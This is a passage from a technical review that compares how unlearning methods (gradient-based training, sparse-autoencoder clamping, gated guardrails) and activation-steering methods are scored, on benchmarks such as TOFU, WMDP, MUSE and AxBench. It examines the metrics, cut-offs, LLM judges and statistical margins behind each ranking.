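| GradDiff | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, ranks last of the eight in the first column and first in the second. It scores 0.97 for forgetting, compared with 0.31 for the retrained model, so it fails even where a model never trained on the authors could guess correctly. This excess forgetting raises its forgetting score but lowers its privacy score.

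Leaving privacy out of the score would also rank the retrained model, which is the ideal, below six of the eight methods. The harmonic mean of its scores for forgetting and usefulness is 0.47. (The published table gives 0.58, apparently carried over from the three-part score.) With privacy included, the retrained model scores higher than all eight methods.

The third column shows how much a method's score can depend on its settings. Dorna and colleagues tuned each method only for forgetting and usefulness, because measuring privacy requires a retrained model, but they included privacy in the final score. Lee and colleagues chose settings using all three. AltPO, which trains a model to give plausible alternative answers, came first in their study with 0.78, compared with 0.15 in Dorna and colleagues' study. The two studies searched somewhat different settings, so the tuning rule may not explain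 the whole gap.

Adding the Unlearning Depth Score to the privacy part changed the ranking much less. NPO and SimNPO swapped second and third places, and the other six methods kept their positions.

### Models that handle images and text

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, repeated the exercise on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They trained it on each of six datasets, three containing the target facts and three without them, at each of five learning rates. They scored 13 metrics for faithfulness and robustness, using the original one-directional approach.

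BLEU, which counts short sequences of words shared with the correct answer, came first with 0.950, and ROUGE-L came second with 0.921. Chen and colleagues did not test Extraction Strength, Exact Memorization or the Unlearning Depth Score, so their study can't show whether the leading metrics for text models keep their places. Seven metrics appear in all three studies, with these overall scores:

| Metric | Text, 2025 | Text, 2026 | Images and text, 2026 |
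|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Probability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| ZLib | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Min-K | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| LOSS | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Min-K++ | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

The rankings are not very consistent across the three studies. ROUGE is fourth of the seven in the first study, last in the second and first in the third. Min-K++ is last in two of the three, and plain probability does fairly well in all of them.

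The training data in Chen and colleagues' study may have favoured BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure shared wording. Dorna and colleagues paraphrased the answers for some of their models, so a model could have learned the right fact in different words. Chen and colleagues paraphrased the questions but kept the answers' wording, though they expanded some answers. This should make knowledge easier to detect with metrics based on shared wording. Chen and colleagues caution that these metrics may depend on how closely the generated and reference answers match.

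The study's own ranking of unlearning methods does not use BLEU. Its forgetting score includes fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice accuracy, which had faithfulness scores of only 0.626 and 0.604. Before any unlearning, the fine-tuned model correctly filled in 13.5% of the blanks about the people to be forgotten. The model that had never seen them, which represents the ideal result of unlearning, filled in 12.5%. On the combined forgetting score, the two models got 0.687 and 0.696. Because the score barely separates them, it is of little use for comparing the methods in between. On the study's overall score, the fine-tuned model beat three of the ten unlearning methods.

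### Small models and invented facts

The main comparisons of text unlearning metrics used 1-billion-parameter models. Larger models may behave differently. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) ran eleven unlearning methods on Llama models of three sizes and found that the smaller models tended to forget too much. The Unlearning Depth Score gave sensible results on 8-billion-parameter models, but Lee and colleagues did not repeat the full comparison of 20 metrics at that size.

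The models also learned the facts about TOFU's fictitious authors in an unusually uniform way, through five or ten passes of fine-tuning on the same small dataset. A fact learned in pretraining may appear in thousands of documents, in many wordings and alongside related facts. Extraction Strength measures exact recall, so it may work better for facts memorised from a few fixed sentences than for facts learned from varied text across the web.

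This limit is hard to remove because few researchers could afford to pretrain 60 large models, some with and some without knowledge about viruses. WMDP and the Harry Potter task start from existing models, so they have no comparable set of models known to lack the knowledge.

The comparisons also leave out LLM judges, which *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes as often more accurate than the classical metrics. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) combines the two approaches, using a token-level extraction score together with judges that grade answers to reworded questions. Tiwary and colleagues ran their experiments with OpenUnlearning's code but measured forgetting by how many of the answer's new names and details the model could recall. This metric was not among the 12 that OpenUnlearning had tested.

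## Unlearning with sparse autoencoders: results at one permitted level of damage

Most of the unlearning methods compared so far retrain the weights, which makes it hard to see what they have removed. A sparse autoencoder seems more transparent. If some of its features respond to text about dangerous biology, a researcher could read their labels, turn them down and know what had been removed. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, using WMDP's biology questions and two small Google models, Gemma 2B and its successor Gemma 2 2B (below, the older and the newer Gemma).

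They recorded how often each feature was active on hazardous biology texts and on Wikipedia articles. They discarded features that were active on more than a small share of the Wikipedia tokens, such as 1%, and from the rest took the 10, 20 or 50 most often active on the hazardous texts. While the model ran, they applied one rule to each chosen feature:

if f > 0, set f = −c

Here f is the feature's activation and c is a fixed positive number. The rule has no effect on text that activates none of the chosen features.

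The negative value was essential. One feature in the older Gemma responded to text about natural selection and adaptation, and was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the right answer with over 99% probability. At about −20, it gave one wrong answer with over 99% probability. If the feature held the knowledge, setting it to zero should have been enough, and should have left the model unsure instead of confidently wrong. But the knowledge may be spread over many features, so that enough remains when one is set to zero.

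Farrell and colleagues compared clamping with RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. They measured side effects by accuracy on MMLU questions about US history, geography, computer science and human ageing, and by added loss, meaning how much worse the model became at predicting 50,000 tokens of ordinary web text. On the newer Gemma, both methods could lower the WMDP score by similar amounts, but clamping reduced MMLU accuracy more and RMU added more loss, so the two measures favoured different methods. They concluded that clamping had "similar or larger unwanted side-effects" and would need a large improvement to succeed.

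### Clamping a random feature instead

A feature has an encoder, which detects when the feature is active, and a decoder, which supplies the direction that clamping pushes the activations in. Perhaps only the detection matters, and any large push while the feature is active disrupts the model enough to spoil its answers. Farrell and colleagues tested this by using the chosen features only as detectors and clamping a randomly selected feature whenever one of them was active.

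On the newer Gemma, the random directions caused much less forgetting than the real directions and added more loss. On the older Gemma, they worked about as well as the real ones.

The older model's result doesn't support the claim that clamping removed a specific concept. The features detected biology, and a push in an unrelated direction then produced the wrong answers. A WMDP score can't distinguish this from removing the knowledge. The newer model's result is more encouraging because the direction clearly mattered, but it shows only that pushing against biology features disrupts biology answers more efficiently than pushing in other directions. As the researchers point out, the weights still contain the knowledge.

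It is also unclear why the models' results differed. The experiments used different layers, autoencoders from different sources and different ways of choosing features, so the model itself may not be the reason.

Some of the forgetting may be unrelated to biology. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers tested only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options. For the older Gemma, this left 172 of 1,273 questions. The model got 39 of these right in every ordering even when it saw only the options, without the question. A lower score on those 39 could mean that the model had become worse at picking answers from the options alone.

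### The best score above 99%

Clamping gives a different result for every choice of features and strength. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, reduced these results to one number so that they could compare autoencoders. Farrell, Lau and Conmy helped to build the unlearning test in this suite of eight evaluations. It tries 16 settings per autoencoder and reports

lowest WMDP accuracy among settings with MMLU accuracy above 0.99

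The test uses the same four MMLU subjects and the same filter, so the original model scores 100% on both sets of questions. It leaves out added loss, the measure on which clamping had done better than RMU.

Holding the permitted damage constant is a sensible way to compare methods that trade forgetting against usefulness. But only about 300 MMLU questions pass the filter for the newer Gemma, so three wrong answers disqualify a setting. The rule also leaves out results just below the threshold. RMU's original result on Zephyr-7B kept 98.3% of the model's MMLU accuracy and would not have qualified under a 99% rule.

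Other researchers have adopted the cut-off. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) used it in *AbsTopK* to evaluate a new type of autoencoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) calls SAEBench the de facto standard and finds two of its other metrics too unreliable to use. Chanin did not audit the unlearning test, which needs a chat model.

### Conditional clamping and the Alignment score

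Which method scores best can depend on the cut-off. *Don't Forget It!* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) compares RMU with two kinds of conditional clamping on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Clamp Prime clamps a feature only when its activation exceeds a small positive threshold. Refusal Clamp uses the same kind of trigger but clamps a different feature, whose label relates to refusal.

They used unfiltered questions and measured how much of the model's above-chance accuracy survived:

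R = (accuracy after − 0.25) / (accuracy before − 0.25)

R cannot exceed 1. These are the results for each method's best setting, judged by a combined score called Alignment:

| Method | WMDP biology accuracy (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) | MMLU retention, R (%) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.6 | 57.1 | 100 | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 | 100 | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 | 93.1 | 0.796 |
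| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 | 88.0 | 0.823 |

(The retention figures imply an original MMLU accuracy of 57.4%, slightly above the published 57.1%, but the order is the same either way.)

If a method must retain 99% on MMLU, RMU wins because it is the only one that qualifies. At 90%, Clamp Prime also qualifies and wins because its WMDP score is lower. At 85%, Refusal Clamp wins. A more aggressive RMU setting might have won at 90% or 85%, so this ranking applies only to these three settings, not to the methods in general.

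Alignment avoids a cut-off by multiplying the two goals together:

Alignment = R(MMLU) × (1 − R(WMDP))

This lets a method trade general ability for more unlearning, instead of limiting how much ability it can lose. Refusal Clamp removed 12% of the model's above-chance performance on MMLU and left 6% of its above-chance performance on WMDP, compared with 19% for RMU. Some developers would refuse that trade. Khoriaty and colleagues list "fewer side effects" than RMU among their contributions, but in their table RMU did no damage on MMLU.

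The lead is also too small to mean much. With 1,273 WMDP questions, the standard error of one accuracy figure is about 1.3 percentage points, which corresponds to nearly 0.04 in Alignment. That is more than twice the gap between Refusal Clamp and RMU. The researchers acknowledge that their set-up probably inflated their score slightly on subjects that touch on biology. They chose features by contrasting hazardous with harmless biology, while RMU was given only Wikipedia as text to preserve.

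Refusal Clamp had the lowest WMDP score of the three, but this is poor evidence that clamping removes biological knowledge. The method resembles the random-direction control, because it detects biology and then pushes the model in a direction unrelated to biology.

### Dynamic guardrails

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, report a much larger gain. Their method, dynamic SAE guardrails (DSG), first decides whether a whole prompt concerns the forbidden subject. It computes

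ρ = tokens that activate any chosen feature / all tokens in the prompt

If ρ exceeds a threshold, DSG clamps the chosen features, and otherwise it leaves the model alone. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of Wikipedia texts would exceed it. Following SAEBench, they filtered the questions and reported the lowest WMDP score for each method that kept at least 99% of MMLU accuracy. They also had GPT-4 grade conversations on MT-Bench, which is marked out of 10. The table shows DSG and four of the six rival methods on the newer Gemma:

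| Method | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MT-Bench after biology unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 100 | 7.36 |
| DSG | 29.6 | 26.7 | 7.78 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 88.0 | 7.21 |
| Ordinary clamping | 59.2 | 52.7 | 7.33 |
| SCRUB | 95.0 | 97.8 | 6.09 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.4 | 98.9 | 7.44 |

RMU does better than ordinary clamping on biology but much worse than it on cybersecurity. Muhamed and colleagues attribute this to the smaller set of cybersecurity texts, but the cut-off may also have excluded stronger RMU settings.

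DSG stayed ahead of the leading rivals at every level of MMLU accuracy above 95%, so its lead doesn't depend on the exact cut-off. Extra tuning doesn't explain the lead either, since the paper lists 280 combinations of settings for RMU and 48 for DSG. The gate clearly helped, because strongly clamping features without it lowered MMLU accuracy, but accuracy stayed above 99% with the gate.

The WMDP test can't measure how precise the gate is. None of the four MMLU subjects is biology, so the gate only has to distinguish biology from subjects such as history. For the cybersecurity test, the researchers replaced computer science with biology, again leaving out the nearest subject. In another experiment, they chose features by searching public labels for "Biology", and this version also beat RMU. The labels describe ordinary science, such as laboratory techniques and gene expression. A gate that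 spoiled the model's answers to every biology question could therefore get an excellent score.

After biology unlearning, the model got three of the 305 MMLU questions wrong with ordinary clamping and two with DSG. All five errors were on questions about human ageing, the subject closest to biology. Five errors are weak evidence, but they too suggest that a test with real biology questions would have shown more damage.

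On the MUSE benchmark, the goal was to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books while keeping knowledge of a fan wiki about them. DSG reduced the score for the books from 33.9 to 1.8, while the score for the wiki rose from 35.3 to 37.1. RMU left the book score at 32.6, but its training ended after ten epochs, before it reached the permitted loss of usefulness, so longer training might have removed more. These results suggest that DSG's gate can separate closely related material, which the WMDP results do not establish.

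*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARIA, a newer method that makes the gate's role explicit. ARIA trains a detector on autoencoder features and makes the model answer "I don't know" whenever the detector fires. The paper proves that expected leakage is at most the detector's miss rate times the worst possible leak, and that false alarms set a matching limit on expected damage. ARIA's benchmark scores therefore mainly measure how well the detector sorts the test inputs.

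### Damage that a multiple-choice cut-off misses

The clearest omission is damage to knowledge close to what was removed. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on high-school and college biology after removing hazardous biology knowledge. RMU lowered the model's score on those questions by 9.1 points, but its overall MMLU score by only 1.7. Their own method, CRISP, which fine-tunes the weights to suppress autoencoder features, lowered the biology score by 2.7 points.

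Multiple-choice questions also don't test writing. In the comparison by Muhamed and colleagues, SCRUB kept 99.35% of MMLU accuracy while its MT-Bench score fell from 7.36 to 6.09. Ashuach and colleagues had a model rate the fluency of answers about biology and infection on a scale from 0 to 2. The original Llama scored 1.24, CRISP 0.77 and RMU 0.56.

Keeping only the MMLU questions that the original model answers most reliably hides further damage. Clamping could remove knowledge that the model recalled less reliably, or lower its confidence in answers it still gets right, without changing the score. The questions also don't test prompts that mix a hazardous subject with a harmless one, which had exposed weaknesses in both RMU and filters in earlier tests.

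When a score includes more side effects, an unlearned model can rank below the original. Ashuach and colleagues took the harmonic mean of five scores: forgetting, nearby knowledge, MMLU, fluency and whether the text addressed the requested concept. The original model scored higher than RMU in all four combinations of model and subject, and higher than CRISP in one. Forgetting has the same weight as each of the other four scores, so a model that forgets nothing can still do well.

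*Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (Hatua, Cano and Subudhi, 2026) divides the added loss on TOFU's forget set by the added loss on its retain set, rather than using a cut-off or a combined score. With GPT-2 Large, this ratio rose from 1.08 to 5.52 as the autoencoder's dictionary grew from about 4,000 features to 64,000. With GPT-2 Small, it fell from 2.34 to 2.03, so a comparison made at one dictionary size may not hold at another. But a ratio of 5 could mean that loss rose by 5 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, or by 0.05 and 0.01, in which case the model would have forgotten almost nothing.

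## Steering methods compared with simply asking the model: AxBench

Researchers can also amplify a sparse autoencoder's features to make a model bring a particular subject into its answers. Simply asking the model to do this is an obvious alternative to any internal method, but early steering papers rarely tested it on more than a few behaviours.

Turner and colleagues illustrated their method with pairs of outputs, such as an insult and a declaration of love that both continued the prompt "I hate you because". The paper that introduced contrastive activation addition relied partly on multiple-choice questions, measuring how much steering raised the probability of the answer showing the target behaviour. It also compared steering with system prompts and fine-tuning, but only for a handful of behaviours.

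A striking pair of outputs shows that steering can work, but not how often. A shift in the model's preference between two options may not carry over to the text it writes. Generation settings can also make a method look better than it is. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) point out in *AXBENCH* that steering papers often apply a repetition penalty when generating text, which ordinary users don't do. Repetition is a common symptom of steering too hard, so the penalty can hide some of the damage.

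### How AxBench works

Wu and colleagues wanted to compare many methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on hundreds of concepts and on responses of ordinary length. They took the concepts from short labels that language models had written for the features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with two layers in each model and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts include "Biographical information about a person" and "Layout attributes in a UI design context".

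For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included the concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. Methods that need training data were trained on these responses. Each method was then tested on whether it brought the concept into answers to ten general instructions. Wu and colleagues ran every steering method at 14 strengths, chose the best strength for each concept using five of the instructions, and reported the score on the other five.

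For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote a steering prompt for each concept, which went before the instruction. The prompt was meant to make the model refer to the concept even where this seemed out of context. "Simply asking" therefore means using a prompt that another model has written with some care. Yang and colleagues later reused the template. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the procedure and reported an average prompt length of 93 tokens.

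GPT-4o-mini also judged the responses. It marked each one 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any mark is 0, the score is 0. A response that is full of the concept but drifts from the question might get marks of 2, 1 and 2, while one that answers the question fully but barely mentions the concept might get 1, 2 and 2. Both score 1.5, though only the first lost a mark for instruction-following. A reader who sees only the overall score can't tell whether a method steers weakly or makes the model drift from the question.

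The lowest possible score above zero is 1, which a response gets by scoring 1 on all three measures. An average well below 1 therefore mostly reflects how many responses scored zero on at least one measure.

The instruction score is also more lenient than its name suggests, because the judge checks only whether the response is on the right topic. A wrong, incoherent or uninformative answer can therefore get full marks. AxBench does not measure truthfulness, safety or general ability. Later evaluations of steering added measures of these.

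### Prompting came first

The table shows average steering scores for eight of the methods, and how well they detect a concept in text:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.157 | 0.917 |
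| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoReFT is a form of fine-tuning that learns small changes to activations instead of weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the AxBench paper, learns a single direction for both detecting a concept and steering toward it. Difference-in-means gets its steering vector in much the same way as contrastive activation addition, by comparing activations from responses with and without the concept.

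Prompting's lead over LoReFT comes almost entirely from the larger model. On Gemma 2 2B, prompting averaged 0.715 over the two layers, LoReFT 0.712 and ReFT-r1 0.571. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting rose to 1.074 and LoReFT to 0.771, while ReFT-r1 fell to 0.516. A larger model is probably better at following written instructions, which doesn't help a steering vector. If so, prompting should lead by more on today's much larger models, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

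The autoencoder's average score of 0.165 means that more than five in six of its responses scored zero, because any response that scores above zero gets at least 1. For prompting, between 45% and 89% of responses scored above zero.

The results table has no row for an unsteered model, which can still score above zero when a concept happens to fit the question. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports unsteered scores on 50 AxBench concepts of 0.164 for a Llama model, 0.159 for Qwen and 0.169 for Gemma. The concepts and models differ from those in the original study, so the comparison is rough, but the autoencoder features may have done no better than no steering.

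### Good detectors that steer badly

For the detection test, each method had to tell passages that contain a concept from passages that don't, including some that use a related word in another sense. The score is again the area under the ROC curve. Difference-in-means did best with 0.942, closely followed by a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations. (Prompting in this test means asking GPT-4o-mini whether the concept is present.)

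These high scores may partly reflect an easy test. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical regularities in text generated by language models.

The rankings for detection and steering differ sharply. The linear probe scored 0.940 for detection but only 0.098 when Wu and colleagues used its direction for steering. They also tested the autoencoders using, for each concept, the feature that best separated the training examples. This raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered steering from 0.165 to 0.157, which suggests that a feature can respond reliably to a subject and still fail to make the model write about it.

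Feature labels are usually based on the texts that activate a feature, so they describe only what the feature detects. Choosing a feature to steer with by its label assumes that it will also make the model produce what it detects.

### Which methods the design favours

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the feature labels are poor. Automatic labelling tends to pick out particular words and miss more abstract ideas, and they wrote that this explains at least part of the autoencoders' low score. Poor labels affect autoencoders more than the other methods. If a label misdescribes a feature, turning that feature up pushes the model towards one subject while the judge scores the output on another. Prompting and the trained methods work from the label's words, so they can succeed even when the label is wrong.

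GPT-4o-mini wrote the steering prompts and the training responses and then judged the results, which may also have helped the autoencoders' rivals. Methods trained on its responses could learn to introduce a concept in a way that it would recognise, but the autoencoders were not trained on those responses.

Other choices favoured the autoencoders. Because the concepts came from feature labels, every concept had at least a nominally matching feature, which users with their own concepts can't count on. Steering methods could also use the best of 14 strengths for each concept, while prompting and fine-tuning had one attempt per instruction. On the other hand, Wu and colleagues chose the training settings for methods such as ReFT-r1 by their detection scores, which, judging by their own results, are a poor guide to steering.

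*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that AxBench's concepts are often very fine-grained and that its test instructions are sampled rather than written to suit them. A model may therefore have to bring UI layout attributes into an explanation of natural selection. Bhalla and colleagues had avoided such mismatches by writing prompts open-ended enough for almost any topic. AxBench's harder pairings show which methods can force a subject into a response, which is a different task from keeping a developer's chatbot consistently polite.

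Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer choosing between two ways to control a chatbot has no reason to reject the better one because training helped it. But a researcher who turns up a feature to test whether it represents baseball can't settle that question by finding that a prompt works better.

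### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that many AxBench features were the wrong ones to steer with. They distinguish input features, which respond to certain words, from output features, which make the model produce certain words. They run each feature's direction through the model's output layer to find the 20 tokens it most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest-activating tokens that are among those 20.

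To get the output score, they turn the feature up strongly while the model continues the phrase "In my experience,". They take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest and compute

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is the increase in P relative to the unmodified model. Computing it takes one pass through the model and no examples of the concept.

Two features of Gemma 2 2B show the contrast. A layer 8 feature that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. At a high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary". A layer 22 feature that promotes the word "hair" has an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Input features were common in early layers and output features in late ones, and few features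 scored high on both. This would explain why choosing features by how well they detect a concept had not helped in AxBench.

Arad and colleagues then removed features with low output scores and scored the rest on Gemma 2 9B:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
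| ReFT-r1 in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe the result as a twofold to threefold improvement, which is roughly right relative to AxBench's own figures. Relative to their unfiltered rerun, filtering multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three-quarters of the total gain over AxBench's figures was already present in that rerun.

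Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun scored higher because they had to sample new instructions, or because LLM judges are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and averaged the marks in a different order. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each response's marks and then averages across responses. Arad and colleagues average each mark over five responses and then take the harmonic mean, which never gives a lower score and often gives a higher one. Suppose one response has marks of 2, 0 and 2 and another has 0, 2 and 2. AxBench gives both responses zero, so their average is zero. Arad and colleagues' method first averages the marks to 1, 1 and 2, which gives a score of 1.2. The filtered features' lead over ReFT-r1 at layer 31 compares scores computed in these two ways, so it is weak evidence that the filtered features steer better.

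The filter also drops a concept from the average when its feature steers badly, rather than finding a better feature for it. The rival methods' scores still cover all 500 concepts, including any that are hard for every method. In an earlier experiment, Arad and colleagues found that even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features, though that experiment used features from all layers. The comparison would have been fair if prompting and LoRA had been scored on only the surviving concepts.

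*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* shows how dropping concepts can raise a method's measured gain. It counts only concepts on which the judge's fluency and instruction scores clear a minimum. When the minimum rose from 1.4 to 1.5, the apparent gain from one simple steering method rose from 96% to 119%. This was because the stricter rule excluded concepts that the method handled badly, not because its steering had improved.

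The output score is still useful for predicting which features are worth trying, but ranking features well is difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several existing ranking methods and found that steering with more of the top-ranked features did not consistently help. Past a certain number, features with little or even negative effect outweighed the useful ones.

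### A rebuttal with new labels

Jørgensen and Hansen selected features and also replaced the labels. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with subjects such as "baseball". They measured the share of each post's tokens on which an autoencoder feature was active, and treated a share above some threshold as a prediction that the post had a given tag. They scored these predictions with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged posts that had the tag) and recall (the share of posts with the tag that were flagged), and made an adjustment so that rare and common tags could be compared.

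They then discarded tags with too few posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They used these pairs to steer Gemma 2 9B at layer 17, which they had left out of all their tuning, and at layer 32.

On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They still scored below prompting, which also improved with the new labels. As a check, Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their original labels and got scores close to AxBench's. This is good evidence that the improvement came from the features and labels rather than a more lenient set-up. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels, so selection mattered as well as labelling. Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference, which suggests that Arad and colleagues' filter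 is not essential if the labels are good.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker. Jørgensen and Hansen reused LoRA's score on the old concepts instead of training it on the new ones. The new concepts are tags such as "baseball" or "China", which are easier to write about than an old concept such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that LoRA would have too. The features also had to pass several filters before the test, so their average leaves out concepts for which the autoencoder had no good feature. The results show autoencoders level with LoRA's old score and behind prompting, despite the claim in the paper's full title that they "can outperform simple baselines".

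Both papers describe choosing the steering strength separately for each feature or concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen say that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all. The difference is that Jørgensen and Hansen used more data to choose it, with 20 instructions per feature and repeated cross-validation, while AxBench used five instructions. They could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the autoencoders available for it, so the method has not yet worked more widely.

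Jørgensen and Hansen's examples also show what AxBench rewards. When they turned up a feature for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The response got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, with an overall score of 1.5. With a feature labelled "spain", the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave it 0 for the concept. In a small trial, students tended to be more generous than GPT-4o-mini with some marks, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the judge favoured one method.

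They don't recommend feature steering for products and describe it as controlled damage to the model. Their stronger claim is about interpretability. If turning up a feature that responds to posts about baseball makes the model write about baseball, the label describes something the feature does, not only a pattern in one dataset. The results support that claim for the features they kept.

### How much the baselines depend on tuning

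AxBench's prompting score seems to be stable. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* obtained 1.079 on Gemma 2 9B, against 1.075 in the original.

The LoRA score looks less secure. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on 500 AxBench concepts with Gemma 2 2B, where Wu and colleagues found about 0.64. For each concept, the newer study used the learning rate with the best steering score on the other 499, while Wu and colleagues tuned LoRA on only ten concepts. The studies may differ in other ways, but better tuning could explain much of the gap. The newer score is well above the 0.731 that prompting reached on the same model in AxBench, so prompting's lead over fine-tuning may reflect how the researchers trained the fine-tuned models. Being "on par with LoRA" is also less impressive, at least if LoRA on the 9B model has similar room for improvement.

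### Methods that score above prompting

In May 2026, two papers introduced steering methods that beat AxBench's prompting scores. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started from prompting itself. They ran a model with and without a steering prompt, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and found that the prompt changed some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their replacement learns when to act:

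h′ = h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction and α is the overall strength. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the learned values w and b determine which tokens are steered and how strongly. The best version steers at every layer and is trained to match the activations that the prompt produces.

In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained one network, FLAS, to steer a model towards any concept, given a written description of it. FLAS moves each activation in three small steps and recalculates the direction after each step. It uses the same strength for every concept, so it needs no tuning when a user names a new concept.

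These are the scores on the layer-20 concept sets, for concepts that the methods had seen in training. HyperSteer is an older method that also works from a written description:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

On concepts not included in its training, FLAS scored far higher than prompting on the smaller model (1.015 against 0.762), but only slightly higher on the larger one (1.113 against 1.091). The 95% confidence interval for FLAS on the smaller model runs from 0.968 to 1.060. If the uncertainty is similar on the larger model, a lead of 0.022 is too small to show that FLAS is better. This pattern fits AxBench's original results, in which prompting was much harder to beat on the larger model.

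FLAS is also far more complex than the single vector that made steering attractive. Its network has 98 million parameters for the smaller model and 255 million for the larger, and was trained on about 16,000 concepts. When trained on 1,900 concepts, it still scored below prompting. Using FLAS is closer to adding a layer to the model than to making a small change to its activations, though it might be worthwhile for someone who wants one new behaviour if the trained network already exists.

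Heyman and Vandeputte broke their scores down into the three marks. Their method beat prompting because it expressed the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the question. This trade-off gives a higher harmonic mean, but a developer who cares more about answering the question might still choose the prompt.

They also tested their method on IFEval, where a script checks whether a response obeys a formatting instruction, such as avoiding commas. The version that had won on AxBench lost to prompting on all four models. On Gemma 2 9B, it scored 71.3%, compared with 85.7% for prompting. Steering is at some disadvantage on this test because a few instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single direction can't convey. With those instructions excluded, another version of the method beat prompting on three of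 the four models.

Prompting and steering can be combined. On Gemma 2 9B, adding a single-layer version of the method to the prompt raised IFEval accuracy from 85.7% to 93.1%, and coherence hardly changed. On Mistral 7B, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

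## Steering methods judged on a wider range of side effects

AxBench's score covers only two side effects, fluency and relevance, so the methods that beat prompting on it in May 2026 might have made the model worse at arithmetic or at refusing dangerous requests without scoring lower.

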